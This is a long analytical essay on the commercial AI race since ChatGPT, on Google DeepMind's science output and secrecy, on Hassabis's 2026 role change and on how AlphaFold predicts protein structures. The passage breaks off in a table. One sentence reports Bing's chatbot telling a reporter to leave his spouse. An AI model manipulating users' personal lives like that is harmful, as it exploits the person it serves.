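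When Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever, who had been thinking about how to model sequences since his doctorate, read their paper the day it went online. Mallaby told Ferriss that Sutskever ran down the corridor and told his colleague Alec Radford to stop what he was doing and build a language model on it. DeepMind, Google's best-known laboratory, left OpenAI to develop the idea for several years. Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence", and around 2019 the company underestimated how much models would improve simply by getting bigger.

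Donations could not pay for the plan. Musk had given OpenAI less than $45 million, and other donors had given a little over $90 million. In the summer of 2017 he and the other founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, but he wanted majority ownership and control. They refused, and he left the board in February 2018. That December he told them OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019, with a cap on what investors could earn. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and in June 2020 OpenAI began selling developers access to its language model GPT-3. So OpenAI had a large corporate investor and paying customers more than two years before ChatGPT, and had taken on both mainly to keep up with Google's computing power.

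### A hurried launch

In the autumn of 2022, several laboratories were holding back chatbots. Google had LaMDA, DeepMind had Sparrow, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, had Claude. Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?* recounts that a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, became convinced that LaMDA was capable of sentient thought and soon lost his job.

Other companies had released language models to the public before ChatGPT. Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022, and the startup Character.AI opened its service in September. In mid-November Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, and took it down after about three days because it wrote authoritative-sounding nonsense. A cautious executive at Google could reasonably have concluded that people would not tolerate a system that made things up.

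OpenAI didn't expect much either. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), the launch on 30 November was so quiet that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it. Some who knew about it bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days. OpenAI had already been selling developers access to similar models, which may be why its staff saw ChatGPT as little more than a new way to use them.

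OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT despite its low expectations. According to *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, some staff doubted that the system was ready, but Altman pushed for the launch to beat competitors and see how people would use it. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, cites a New York Times story that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged. Mallaby writes that OpenAI acted on a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot.

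The accounts agree about the motive, though only Mallaby's includes the rumour. They may rely on some of the same people inside OpenAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent. But if they are even roughly right, fear of a competitor helped produce ChatGPT, so the competition must have already begun.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic had chosen to wait. The best-known discussion of that choice is in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper that CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published in October 2023. Helen Toner, one of its authors, worked at CSET and was on OpenAI's board. The paper is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that will hurt a government or company if it fails to keep its word. Anyone can promise to be careful, so a promise is more believable when keeping it requires a sacrifice.

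Toner and her co-authors used Claude as an example. Anthropic held it back until another company had released a similar product, accepting that it might lose revenue. They wrote that the delay showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur", in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. Altman objected to the paper and reportedly tried to get Toner off the board. The quarrel contributed to the board's decision to dismiss him that November. The dismissal lasted four and a half days.

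The passage is fairly weak evidence that ChatGPT caused the race. The hedge "appeared" is in the original, which mentions the launch to illustrate how companies show their intentions. The passage is more useful for explaining why restraint failed. Anthropic accepted the disadvantages of waiting, but if OpenAI believed that Claude was about to come out, the competitor that most needed to know about this restraint was unaware of it. A public commitment from Anthropic not to release first might have done more good than a private decision.

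Even a clear signal would have had limited effect. Anthropic was waiting for somebody else to go first, and it released Claude in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. A company can avoid starting a race by waiting, but the wait ends as soon as one competitor decides to release.

### Google's "wartime"

ChatGPT grew very quickly, though the most famous count of its users is doubtful. Many reports said it had 100 million users after two months. Willison points out that this was an estimate by SimilarWeb, a company that infers traffic partly from browser extensions. He prefers the New York Times figure of more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, which came from two people with knowledge of the numbers. Either number of users was enough to frighten Google, which made most of its money from search.

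Knowles writes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red" and demanded that DeepMind turn to building its own large language model. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023 and opened it to users in March. Microsoft released a chatbot for its Bing search engine, and the chatbot soon told a New York Times reporter to leave his spouse. Musk also started a new AI company, xAI, in March. Within four months of ChatGPT's launch, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had all released chatbots to at least some of the public.

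Google's announcement of the April 2023 merger that put Hassabis in charge of Google DeepMind says that progress was faster than ever, and that a single team backed by Google's computers would speed it up further. It does not mention OpenAI. Hassabis later gave Fortune a more practical reason, which was that even Google did not have enough computing power for two frontier projects. This problem was older than ChatGPT. By 2017, Sutskever had heard that large experiments at Google Brain were using up DeepMind researchers' computing quotas. Google put up with the inefficiency for years, then announced the merger less than five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

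Around the time of the merger, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". Three years later he gave Abram a more measured list of gains and losses, but his earlier remarks are probably closer to how the race felt while Google was losing it. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". By February 2026 Hassabis was telling Fortune how proud he was of "getting the shipping culture going" at Google. By then, Google's Gemini 3 had also prompted OpenAI to declare its own code red.

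### What the companies spent

Capital spending is a useful check on these stories because companies have to report it. The table shows what Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent on property and equipment, mostly data centres and the machines in them, according to their annual reports. It leaves out Amazon, which spends more than any of them in some years, because much of that money goes on warehouses.

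| Year | Alphabet | Microsoft (year to June) | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $24bn | $14bn | $15bn | $53bn |
| 2020 | $22bn | $15bn | $15bn | $53bn |
| 2021 | $25bn | $21bn | $19bn | $64bn |
| 2022 | $31bn | $24bn | $31bn | $87bn |
| 2023 | $32bn | $28bn | $27bn | $87bn |
| 2024 | $53bn | $44bn | $37bn | $134bn |
| 2025 | $91bn | $65bn | $70bn | $226bn |

(Some totals differ slightly from the sum of the rounded figures.)

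Early in 2026, Alphabet forecast that it would spend $175 to $185 billion that year, and Meta forecast $115 to $135 billion. Together, the two companies expected to spend more than all three had spent the year before.

Spending was already rising before ChatGPT. It grew by about 65% between 2019 and 2022, and if it had grown by another 65% over the next three years, the companies would have spent about $143 billion in 2025. They actually spent $226 billion. The difference of more than $80 billion is a rough measure of how far spending during the race exceeded the earlier trend.

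The growth in spending cannot all be credited to ChatGPT. The companies do not separate AI from the rest of their spending, and before 2022 much of the growth came from ordinary cloud computing, social media and, at Meta, virtual reality. Total spending also hardly moved in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch. Some delay was to be expected, because data centres take time to plan and build and Meta was cutting costs that year. But by 2024 the companies were also responding to much better models and to one another's budgets.

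The contest far outgrew anything its founders had planned for. In 2017 Sutskever thought that $10 billion of hardware might be enough for AGI. In 2025 these three companies spent more than twenty times that amount. OpenAI, which had once asked for $12 million of chips, had by autumn 2025 committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of computing while bringing in about $13 billion a year, according to CSET's newsletter.

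### ChatGPT, or the sale of DeepMind?

OpenAI was already trying to stay ahead of competitors before ChatGPT, which is why it took Microsoft's money, built its models and hurried out the chatbot. But without the launch, other companies' next moves are hard to explain. Google had kept LaMDA from the general public for well over a year, then released Bard within four months of ChatGPT. Anthropic also stopped waiting. Nothing else that winter gave so many companies the same reason to move at once.

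Google's purchase of DeepMind explains that earlier part much better. The purchase alarmed Musk and gave Altman a company to define OpenAI against. When Fortune's interviewer put this to Hassabis, he didn't dispute it and talked about "butterfly effects". He had sold DeepMind to get the computing power and peace he needed for science. The explanation is uncomfortable for him because it means the sale helped create OpenAI, which ended that peace, and so helped cause the race he regrets.

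The sale can explain only part of the race. DeepMind set out in 2010 to be the first company to build AGI, so the ambition to win existed before Google bought it. Readers of the emails on LessWrong disagree about how much Musk's fear of Page mattered. One argues that OpenAI would never have started without it. Another thinks that people like Musk want to do the most important thing in the world themselves, and that he would have found some other fault with whoever was ahead. If Facebook had won the bidding, Altman might have written much the same email about Facebook. For eight years after the sale, the rivalry produced research papers, game-playing programs and a modest business selling access to models, but it did not make Google reorganise itself around a chatbot.

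The remaining view, that ChatGPT sped up a race already under way, fits the evidence best, although it is also the easiest to defend, since almost any history would fit some version of it. It becomes more informative if we specify what changed. Before November 2022, the laboratories competed for researchers, computing power and prestige, and a company could keep a chatbot private without losing much. Afterwards, they competed for hundreds of millions of users, and every month of delay visibly set a company back. Hassabis was therefore right that the launch produced the commercial race, but the race to build AGI had begun several years earlier, and he was one of the first to enter it.

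Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, partly because of the rivalry between the United States and China. The LessWrong reviewer is unconvinced and suspects people use China to justify a competition they want for other reasons. One of the emails gives this suspicion some support. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI and wrote that it was "maybe another reason to change course". He and his colleagues had already been discussing a for-profit structure the week before.

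### If OpenAI had waited

Another company would probably have released something similar fairly soon. Google had published the transformer for anyone to use, and at least four organisations had working chatbots. In January 2023 Hassabis told Time magazine that DeepMind was considering a private trial of its chatbot Sparrow that year. OpenAI had also finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so even if Altman had cancelled ChatGPT in November 2022, the company would have had a more impressive model to sell a few months later.

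The race might have started later without ChatGPT, because nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be. Developers had been able to pay for GPT-3 since 2020, and none had made anything like ChatGPT with it. Google had its reputation and advertising business to protect, Anthropic was waiting for someone else to go first, and Meta had just embarrassed itself with Galactica. Without ChatGPT's success, these reasons to hold back would have lasted longer. A small private trial of Sparrow, DeepMind's chatbot, would not have led Google to declare a code red as ChatGPT did.

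Even so, the delay would probably not have lasted more than a year or two. OpenAI needed revenue to pay for its computers, Microsoft wanted a return on its investment, and startups such as Character.AI had no search business to lose. A success by any of them would have had the same effect as ChatGPT. Hassabis wanted ten or twenty more years in the laboratory, which would have required several competing companies to hold back at the same time, for reasons stronger than fear of embarrassment.

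## Did the race draw Google DeepMind away from science?

At Stanford in June 2026, Hassabis said there should be twenty AlphaFolds by now. He was talking about the whole field, but he had run one of its largest laboratories throughout the race, so he would be partly responsible for any shortfall. Google DeepMind has released scientific systems somewhat faster since ChatGPT than before. The race has more clearly affected what the laboratory publishes about AI itself and the work it gives some of its best scientists.

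### Scientific systems before and after ChatGPT

DeepMind built eight well-known scientific systems in the four years between 2018 and the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Two were versions of AlphaFold. The other six forecast rain an hour or two ahead, predicted gene activity from DNA, modelled the electrons in molecules, controlled the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor, restored damaged Greek inscriptions and found faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). The table lists eleven from the next three years, each with one result from the paper or announcement that introduced it.

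| Date | System | Purpose | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AlphaMissense | Predicting which small changes to proteins cause disease | Sorted 89% of 71 million possible changes into probably harmful or probably harmless |
| November 2023 | GraphCast | Ten-day weather forecasts | Beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures |
| November 2023 | GNoME | Finding new crystals | Predicted 380,000 stable materials |
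| January 2024 | AlphaGeometry | Proving theorems in geometry | Solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems |
| May 2024 | AlphaFold 3 | Structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA and drugs | Improved on earlier methods by at least 50% for proteins' interactions with other kinds of molecule |
| November 2024 | AlphaQubit | Identifying errors in quantum computers | Made 6% fewer errors than the most accurate earlier method |
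| December 2024 | GenCast | The range of likely weather up to 15 days ahead | Beat the leading conventional system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve | Discovering algorithms | Found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 |
| June 2025 | AlphaGenome | Predicting how changes in DNA affect genes | Matched or beat the best existing models on 24 of 26 tests |
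| July 2025 | AlphaEarth Foundations | Mapping land from satellite data | Had 24% lower error, on average, than comparable models |
| November 2025 | WeatherNext 2 | Global weather forecasts | Ran eight times faster than its predecessor |

By this count, the laboratory went from about two systems a year to nearly four. That makes it hard to argue that Google simply replaced science with chatbots. Most of the systems are also narrow, like the ones Hassabis wanted more of, and they came out while he was responsible for Gemini.

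The count makes the later period look somewhat better than it was. The 2023 merger gave Hassabis many more researchers, so the laboratory could release more science while devoting a smaller share of its effort to it. A count also gives a faster weather model the same weight as AlphaFold 2, and some results have held up less well than others. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's crystals in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

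This kind of research also takes years, so a change of priorities in 2023 might not show until much later. The GraphCast team posted its first paper less than a month after ChatGPT appeared, and must have done most of the work before Google declared a code red. Seven of the eleven systems continue research that DeepMind had begun before ChatGPT, on proteins, the genome, weather and matrix multiplication. If the race has discouraged scientists from starting on new problems, the effect is more likely to appear in work from the late 2020s than in the systems in this table.

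### Staff and computing power

Google does not publish how it divides DeepMind's staff and chips between Gemini and science, so nobody outside the company can say whether science's share has shrunk, or by how much. The total resources have certainly grown. Alphabet's capital spending roughly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so science could have received a smaller share of the chips and still had more of them than before.

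Hassabis has acknowledged some strain. In January 2026 he told Albergotti that in an era of "full commercialization" a laboratory has "to balance serving with training" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, 2026). Serving means running a finished model for users, and a chip doing this can't also train a new model, whether general or scientific. The Gemini app had about 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025, according to The Next Web, and more than 950 million by August 2026, according to staff memos by Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

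The Financial Times provided a partial count of staff changes in July 2026, when it looked at what had become of the researchers who wrote the AlphaFold papers. The Decoder's summary, *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, reports that DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work over the past year and that nearly a quarter of its full-time authors had left. DeepMind confirmed the moves. Some of the researchers now work on projects built around Gemini, but others went to enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics or Isomorphic Labs, so the moves did not take all of them away from science.

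Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's AI for Science team, told the newspaper that for nine years the strategy had been to pick "grand challenges" and give every project a concrete goal. "The strategy has evolved," he said. DeepMind now also builds systems on Gemini that can assist scientists in many fields and may eventually automate part of their work. This differs quite a bit from the plan Hassabis described to Abram, in which researchers would have built a separate system for each important problem.

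Biologists outside the company were fairly relaxed about the news. John Moult, who co-founded the contest in which AlphaFold 2 proved itself in 2020, told *Scientific American* in "DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed" that DeepMind had chosen a problem with a clear test of success and had succeeded. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School asked, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" A DeepMind spokesperson said many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, so they are harder to blame on the troubles of 2026.

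Moult and Marks are convincing about AlphaFold itself, although Moult also listed related problems that remain unsolved, such as how proteins change shape as they work. It matters more whether DeepMind gave the people who built AlphaFold another problem of that size, and for at least two of them it did not. Early in 2026 John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, and his AlphaFold colleague Jonas Adler joined Code Strike, a team Google had assembled to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI on programming. They may have wanted the change, and two people are a tiny part of the laboratory. Still, their move is the most direct evidence that the race took scientists away from science, and Jumper was DeepMind's best-known scientist after Hassabis.

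### What DeepMind stopped publishing

In 2022, just before the race began, DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, behind only Meta and the rest of Google. Sifted, a European technology news site, reported the figures, which came from the search startup Zeta Alpha. Later figures would not be strictly comparable, because the merger combined two groups that Zeta Alpha had counted separately.

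There is better evidence that DeepMind changed its publishing rules. In spring 2025, seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times about new restrictions, and The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) and others then reported their account. Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers needed several approvals before publishing and that some papers had to wait six months. The embargo applied to work that the company considered strategic. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher on the Transformer, the design that made ChatGPT possible: "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

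According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the scientists also told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back papers in which Google's own models did badly, and others that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. This is more serious than the embargo, because when a laboratory publishes only the comparisons its models win, outsiders overestimate those models, and waiting six months does not correct the error.

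Even a delay can hold back other researchers, because they build on one another's results. If four papers each depend on the one before, and each is held for six months, the last appears two years late. Other groups may spend their money rediscovering what DeepMind already knows, or repeating experiments that DeepMind knows have failed. University researchers suffer most, since they have the fewest chips to waste. Six months is also a long time by the industry's current standards. In 2026, Google released four versions of Flash, its smaller Gemini model, in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*).

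The restrictions mainly concern research on AI, but biologists had already faced similar ones. DeepMind and Isomorphic described AlphaFold 3 in Nature in May 2024 without releasing its code. Outside scientists could use the system only through a website, which limited their daily predictions and did not let them try drug molecules of their own choosing. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest. DeepMind released the code that November but offered the trained model only to academic researchers. By then several groups had spent months building their own versions. Scientific American's experts are probably right that such versions are a reason not to worry about AlphaFold's future, but much of that effort went into reproducing a system that already existed.

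ChatGPT is at most a partial explanation for this. DeepMind had also taken more than seven months to release the code of AlphaFold 2, from November 2020 to July 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The later system came with tighter terms partly because Isomorphic hoped to make money from it, a motive that would have existed without a chatbot race. Hassabis told Abram that he would have liked to see many companies like Isomorphic. Each would have had some reason to keep its best model to itself.

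Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, warned in The Next Web that under the 2025 rules it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold so readily. She was too pessimistic about biology, at least at first, since DeepMind opened AlphaGenome to researchers for non-commercial use less than three months later.

Hassabis does not deny that the laboratory has become more secretive. He told Albergotti that commercial pressure meant some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. He remembered when only a few dozen researchers worked seriously on AI and most of them were friends. People at other laboratories had told Albergotti that secrecy makes little difference, because staff change companies so often that the research might as well be public. Hassabis thinks secrecy does slow progress, as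 do shortages of parts such as memory chips, and he added that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast".

So the secrecy Hassabis dislikes as a scientist may give him a little of the delay he wanted. But secrecy is a poor substitute for the slow path he described to Abram, because companies that hide their results can't check one another's work.

### Missed deadlines and departures

Speaking to 20VC in April 2026, Hassabis presented the faster pace as a success. He said that Google DeepMind had needed to be "scrappier" and to "ship things really quickly", and that he talked to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, every day. He ran Isomorphic in what he called a "second workday", starting at about ten at night. He has often said that improving human health is the most important use of AI, but by then he was doing much of his own work on health at night, after working on Gemini.

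The sense of success did not last long. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash at its annual developer conference in May, and wrote in *Gemini 3.5* that it was also "hard at work" on 3.5 Pro, the larger flagship. It promised to release Pro in June, but missed that date and another in mid-July. 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* summarises a Bloomberg report that Google changed the model's training data in late June to make it better at programming, with disappointing results. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro*, drawing on the same reporting, also blames Google's complicated organisation, in which DeepMind, Google Cloud, Android and the consumer teams ran overlapping coding projects.

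Two departures in one week in June made things worse. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, went to OpenAI. Less than two years earlier, Google had paid billions of dollars to hire him and his team from the startup he ran, according to Cai's Reuters report, *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*. Jumper announced he was going to Anthropic, where Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, would join him.

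The available accounts don't show that Jumper left in protest at being a scientist whom Google had set to work on coding, though he may have felt that way. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), an investigation for Fortune, three current DeepMind employees and one former employee gave other reasons for the departures as a whole: rivals were offering a great deal of money, people were frustrated at being behind, and some wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Anthropic had also launched Claude Science, a product for biology and drug discovery, earlier in the year, so a biologist who left Google for Anthropic was not necessarily giving up science.

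### The August reorganisation

On 5 August Google announced that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and took the new post of chief scientist of Alphabet, while continuing to lead Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took charge as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to found Discovery Loop with his colleagues Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Alphabet's shares fell about 4%.

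Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a social purpose as well as profit. According to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, it aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, and Google is an investor. Contrasting it with a public company like Google, Dean told the New York Times that the founders might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests" (quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*). Of all the departures, Dean's fits best with the idea that commercial pressure drives scientists out, though Google is helping to fund his new company.

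Pichai told staff that he and Hassabis had long been discussing a role in which Hassabis could focus fully on shaping the future of AGI. He wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work and stay focused on the AI frontier", and that the changes would let it do this while pursuing both AGI and science. In his own memo, Hassabis explained the timing by saying that AGI was close. He wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture". A month earlier, in his essay on frontier AI, he had used the same words to ask for this on humanity's behalf. He also planned to spend more time on Isomorphic, and wrote that AI ought to prove its value by helping to "finally cure diseases like cancer".

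These are clearly the concerns behind his regret, and the new job looks closer to the life he told Abram he would have preferred. But the evidence doesn't show that he resigned because he regretted the race. Hassabis did not mention ChatGPT, the race or the slower path in his memo, and he gave no sign that he was making up for anything. He also praised Gemini's success and wrote that Google had everything it needed to lead.

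Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, offers a more personal explanation. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said that the change had been developing for at least a year and that nobody had pushed him out. They said he had struggled to find satisfaction as a technology executive rather than a scientist, and had gradually handed Gemini over to Kavukcuoglu. If they are right, he began to withdraw at about the time he spoke to the Guardian, when Google's position in the race was improving, which counts against the theory that he left because of the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro. But both sources are anonymous and seem sympathetic to him.

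Three DeepMind engineers saw the change differently. They told Fortune it was part of a longer shift of power from London, where Hassabis works, to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) also found employees who thought the laboratory was losing influence and pointed out that Kavukcuoglu had not received the title of chief executive.

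Google disputed this. A spokesperson told Fortune that power was not moving to Mountain View, that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy. The spokesperson also called Hassabis's job an expanded role, whereas Alphabet told Reuters that he would have few direct reports.

Employees also complained to Fortune about working conditions. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" and said people burn out when every week is a crisis. The engineer had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini team's part of the office, unlike Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who had come out of retirement to help. A former employee called Hassabis "known but not seen". Google replied that AI is an intensely competitive field, that some researchers had publicly said how much they enjoyed the work,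 and that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View. Staff were also in dispute with the company over its defence contracts, which had prompted a campaign for a union.

Four employees are too few to represent a laboratory of thousands, and satisfied employees rarely contact reporters. Their complaints about Google's control also predate the chatbot race. Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman once spent three years trying to take DeepMind out of Google, with a pledge of $1 billion from Reid Hoffman, according to Mallaby's account in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). Google refused to let them leave. The race made the laboratory more important to Google, which gave Google more reason to keep control of it.

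### Did DeepMind compete too little?

Many people at Google complained of the opposite, that Hassabis had let science distract the company from the race. Cai writes that some former colleagues thought he often put scientific goals ahead of making money, and that he had made winning a Nobel Prize one of DeepMind's business objectives. His allies inside Google denied that he neglected the business. Scientific American mentions reports that his decision to give AlphaFold away caused friction, because it brought Google prestige but little revenue. On the day he stepped back, senior leaders in Google Cloud welcomed Kavukcuoglu, whom they expected to steer Gemini towards products.

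They had some reason for concern. By August, Google's models were about six months behind the best on coding, according to Albergotti. Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google's strongest released model at the time, ranked below models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Coding ability turned out to matter to many people besides programmers, because companies were using the same technology to build agents that organise files and draft documents. Google's spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve at this.

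This doesn't show that science distracted DeepMind. One of the engineers in Fortune's report dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. On this account, DeepMind was competing hard but on the wrong product, which it had chosen because ChatGPT frightened Google in 2022. The overlapping coding projects that Bloomberg described were an organisational problem that Google could have had even without a team working on proteins.

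Alphabet reported quarterly revenue of $120 billion in July 2026, so it is also doubtful that AlphaFold or the weather models took much away from Gemini. Science and Gemini do compete for good researchers, who are scarcer than money, but in the case of Jumper and Adler, Google had already chosen coding.

Google recovered some ground in the autumn. It showed its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*) and announced its general release on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Jumper had left by then. Google had moved him off biology to help it catch up with rivals on coding, and within months he had joined one of those rivals.

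## Would more systems like AlphaFold have cured cancer?

Hassabis said only that narrow systems might have cured cancer, given more time in the laboratory. A cure by the end of 2026 was very unlikely, however many systems like AlphaFold DeepMind had built since 2022. A new drug spends most of its development in trials on patients, which AlphaFold does not shorten. His plan looks better over the ten or twenty years he wanted to give it, but how much better depends on which steps in finding a cancer drug resemble the problem AlphaFold solved.

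### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and most drugs work by attaching to part of a protein. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take years. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Hassabis cited an estimate that a typical protein could take about 10^300 shapes, yet real proteins fold into the right one within milliseconds.

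AlphaFold 2 begins with the protein's sequence and searches databases for related sequences, mostly versions of the same protein in other species. One database covers about 2.2 billion sequences. The program lines up the related sequences under the original, so that each column shows one position in the chain across many species. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* explains that amino acids that touch each other tend to mutate together. If one becomes bulkier, for instance, the protein may stop working unless the other becomes smaller. So when two columns keep changing together, those positions are probably close in the folded protein, even if they are far apart on the chain.

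The next stage is a neural network that relates pairs of amino acids. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network works with two tables. One contains the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids, with information about their relative positions. The network has 48 layers of the same design, and each layer uses each table to improve the other. It also checks the pairs in threes, because distances in real space have to be consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.

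A second network turns this information into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at a single point, and moves and rotates them into place. At first it lets the pieces move as if they were not joined in a chain, which makes it easier to adjust every part of the protein at once. AlphaFold then refines the result by feeding it back through both networks, making four passes in all.

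AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how accurately it has placed that amino acid. Jumper and colleagues compared these scores with the actual accuracy on 10,795 protein chains that AlphaFold had not seen in training, and found a correlation of 0.76. A biologist interested in one region of a protein can therefore check whether the prediction is likely to be reliable there.

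AlphaFold 2 proved itself in 2020 at CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Entrants receive protein sequences and predict the proteins' shapes, which other scientists have found by experiment but not published, or are about to find. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, predictions improved slowly until 2016, and difficult proteins remained out of reach. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Hassabis said in his lecture that experimentalists needed an average error below 1 ångström for predictions to be useful to them.

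AlphaFold has limits that matter for medicine. On a larger and less selective set of proteins, its median error was 1.46 ångströms. It was much less accurate when it could find fewer than about thirty related sequences, and on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins. It also predicts the shape most likely to appear in the public archive of solved structures, but many proteins change shape as they work or when a drug attaches.

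### Sixty-three years of folding

In 2021 DeepMind was planning the usual kind of service, in which biologists would send in a sequence and wait for a prediction. Hassabis told Abram, in the transcript on Versolexis, that he was doing sums on his phone during the meeting when he realised DeepMind could fold every known protein. Scientists knew of about 200 million. At ten seconds each, folding them all would take two billion seconds, which is about 63 years on one machine or one year on 64.

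Jumper and colleagues report slower times than Hassabis's ten seconds. On one graphics processor, a single version of the network took about 36 seconds for a protein of 256 amino acids and 66 seconds for one of 384. At those speeds, the whole job would need roughly 230 to 420 processors for a year, plus ordinary computers to search the databases. That is still a small job for Google, so Hassabis's conclusion holds even if his figure was too low.

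After decades of experiments, biologists knew the positions of only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021), which used AlphaFold to predict the structures of almost all human proteins. Scientists have since used AlphaFold to study antibiotic resistance and to design enzymes that digest plastic. Hassabis told Abram that it especially helps people working on crops and on neglected diseases such as leishmaniasis, who rarely have the money to find structures by experiment.

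Abram had looked for a drug that AlphaFold had helped develop and that she could take now, but hadn't easily found one. When she asked Hassabis for his favourite example, he chose the nuclear pore complex, a ring that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus. Biologists worked out its structure with AlphaFold's help. This was an important discovery in basic biology, but it isn't a drug. Hassabis said that a protein's structure is "only one small part of the drug discovery process".

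### Which cancer problems look like protein folding?

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis said a problem is suitable for AI if it has an enormous number of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Protein folding had the first two and a good deal of data. Scientists could compare predictions with experimental structures, and over fifty years they had deposited about 170,000 of these structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

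The archive of protein structures used to train AlphaFold was much more expensive than the AI. Jumper and colleagues report that a full training run took about eleven days on 128 processor cores. That is a tiny amount of computing compared with training a modern chatbot, so a shortage of chips is probably not the main reason there aren't twenty AlphaFolds. For most problems in medicine, nobody has spent fifty years collecting comparable data.

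| Problem in cancer research | How scientists measure success | Available data |
|---|---|---|
| How a drug molecule fits into a protein | Comparison with an experimental structure | Large public archive, but thin for new kinds of molecule |
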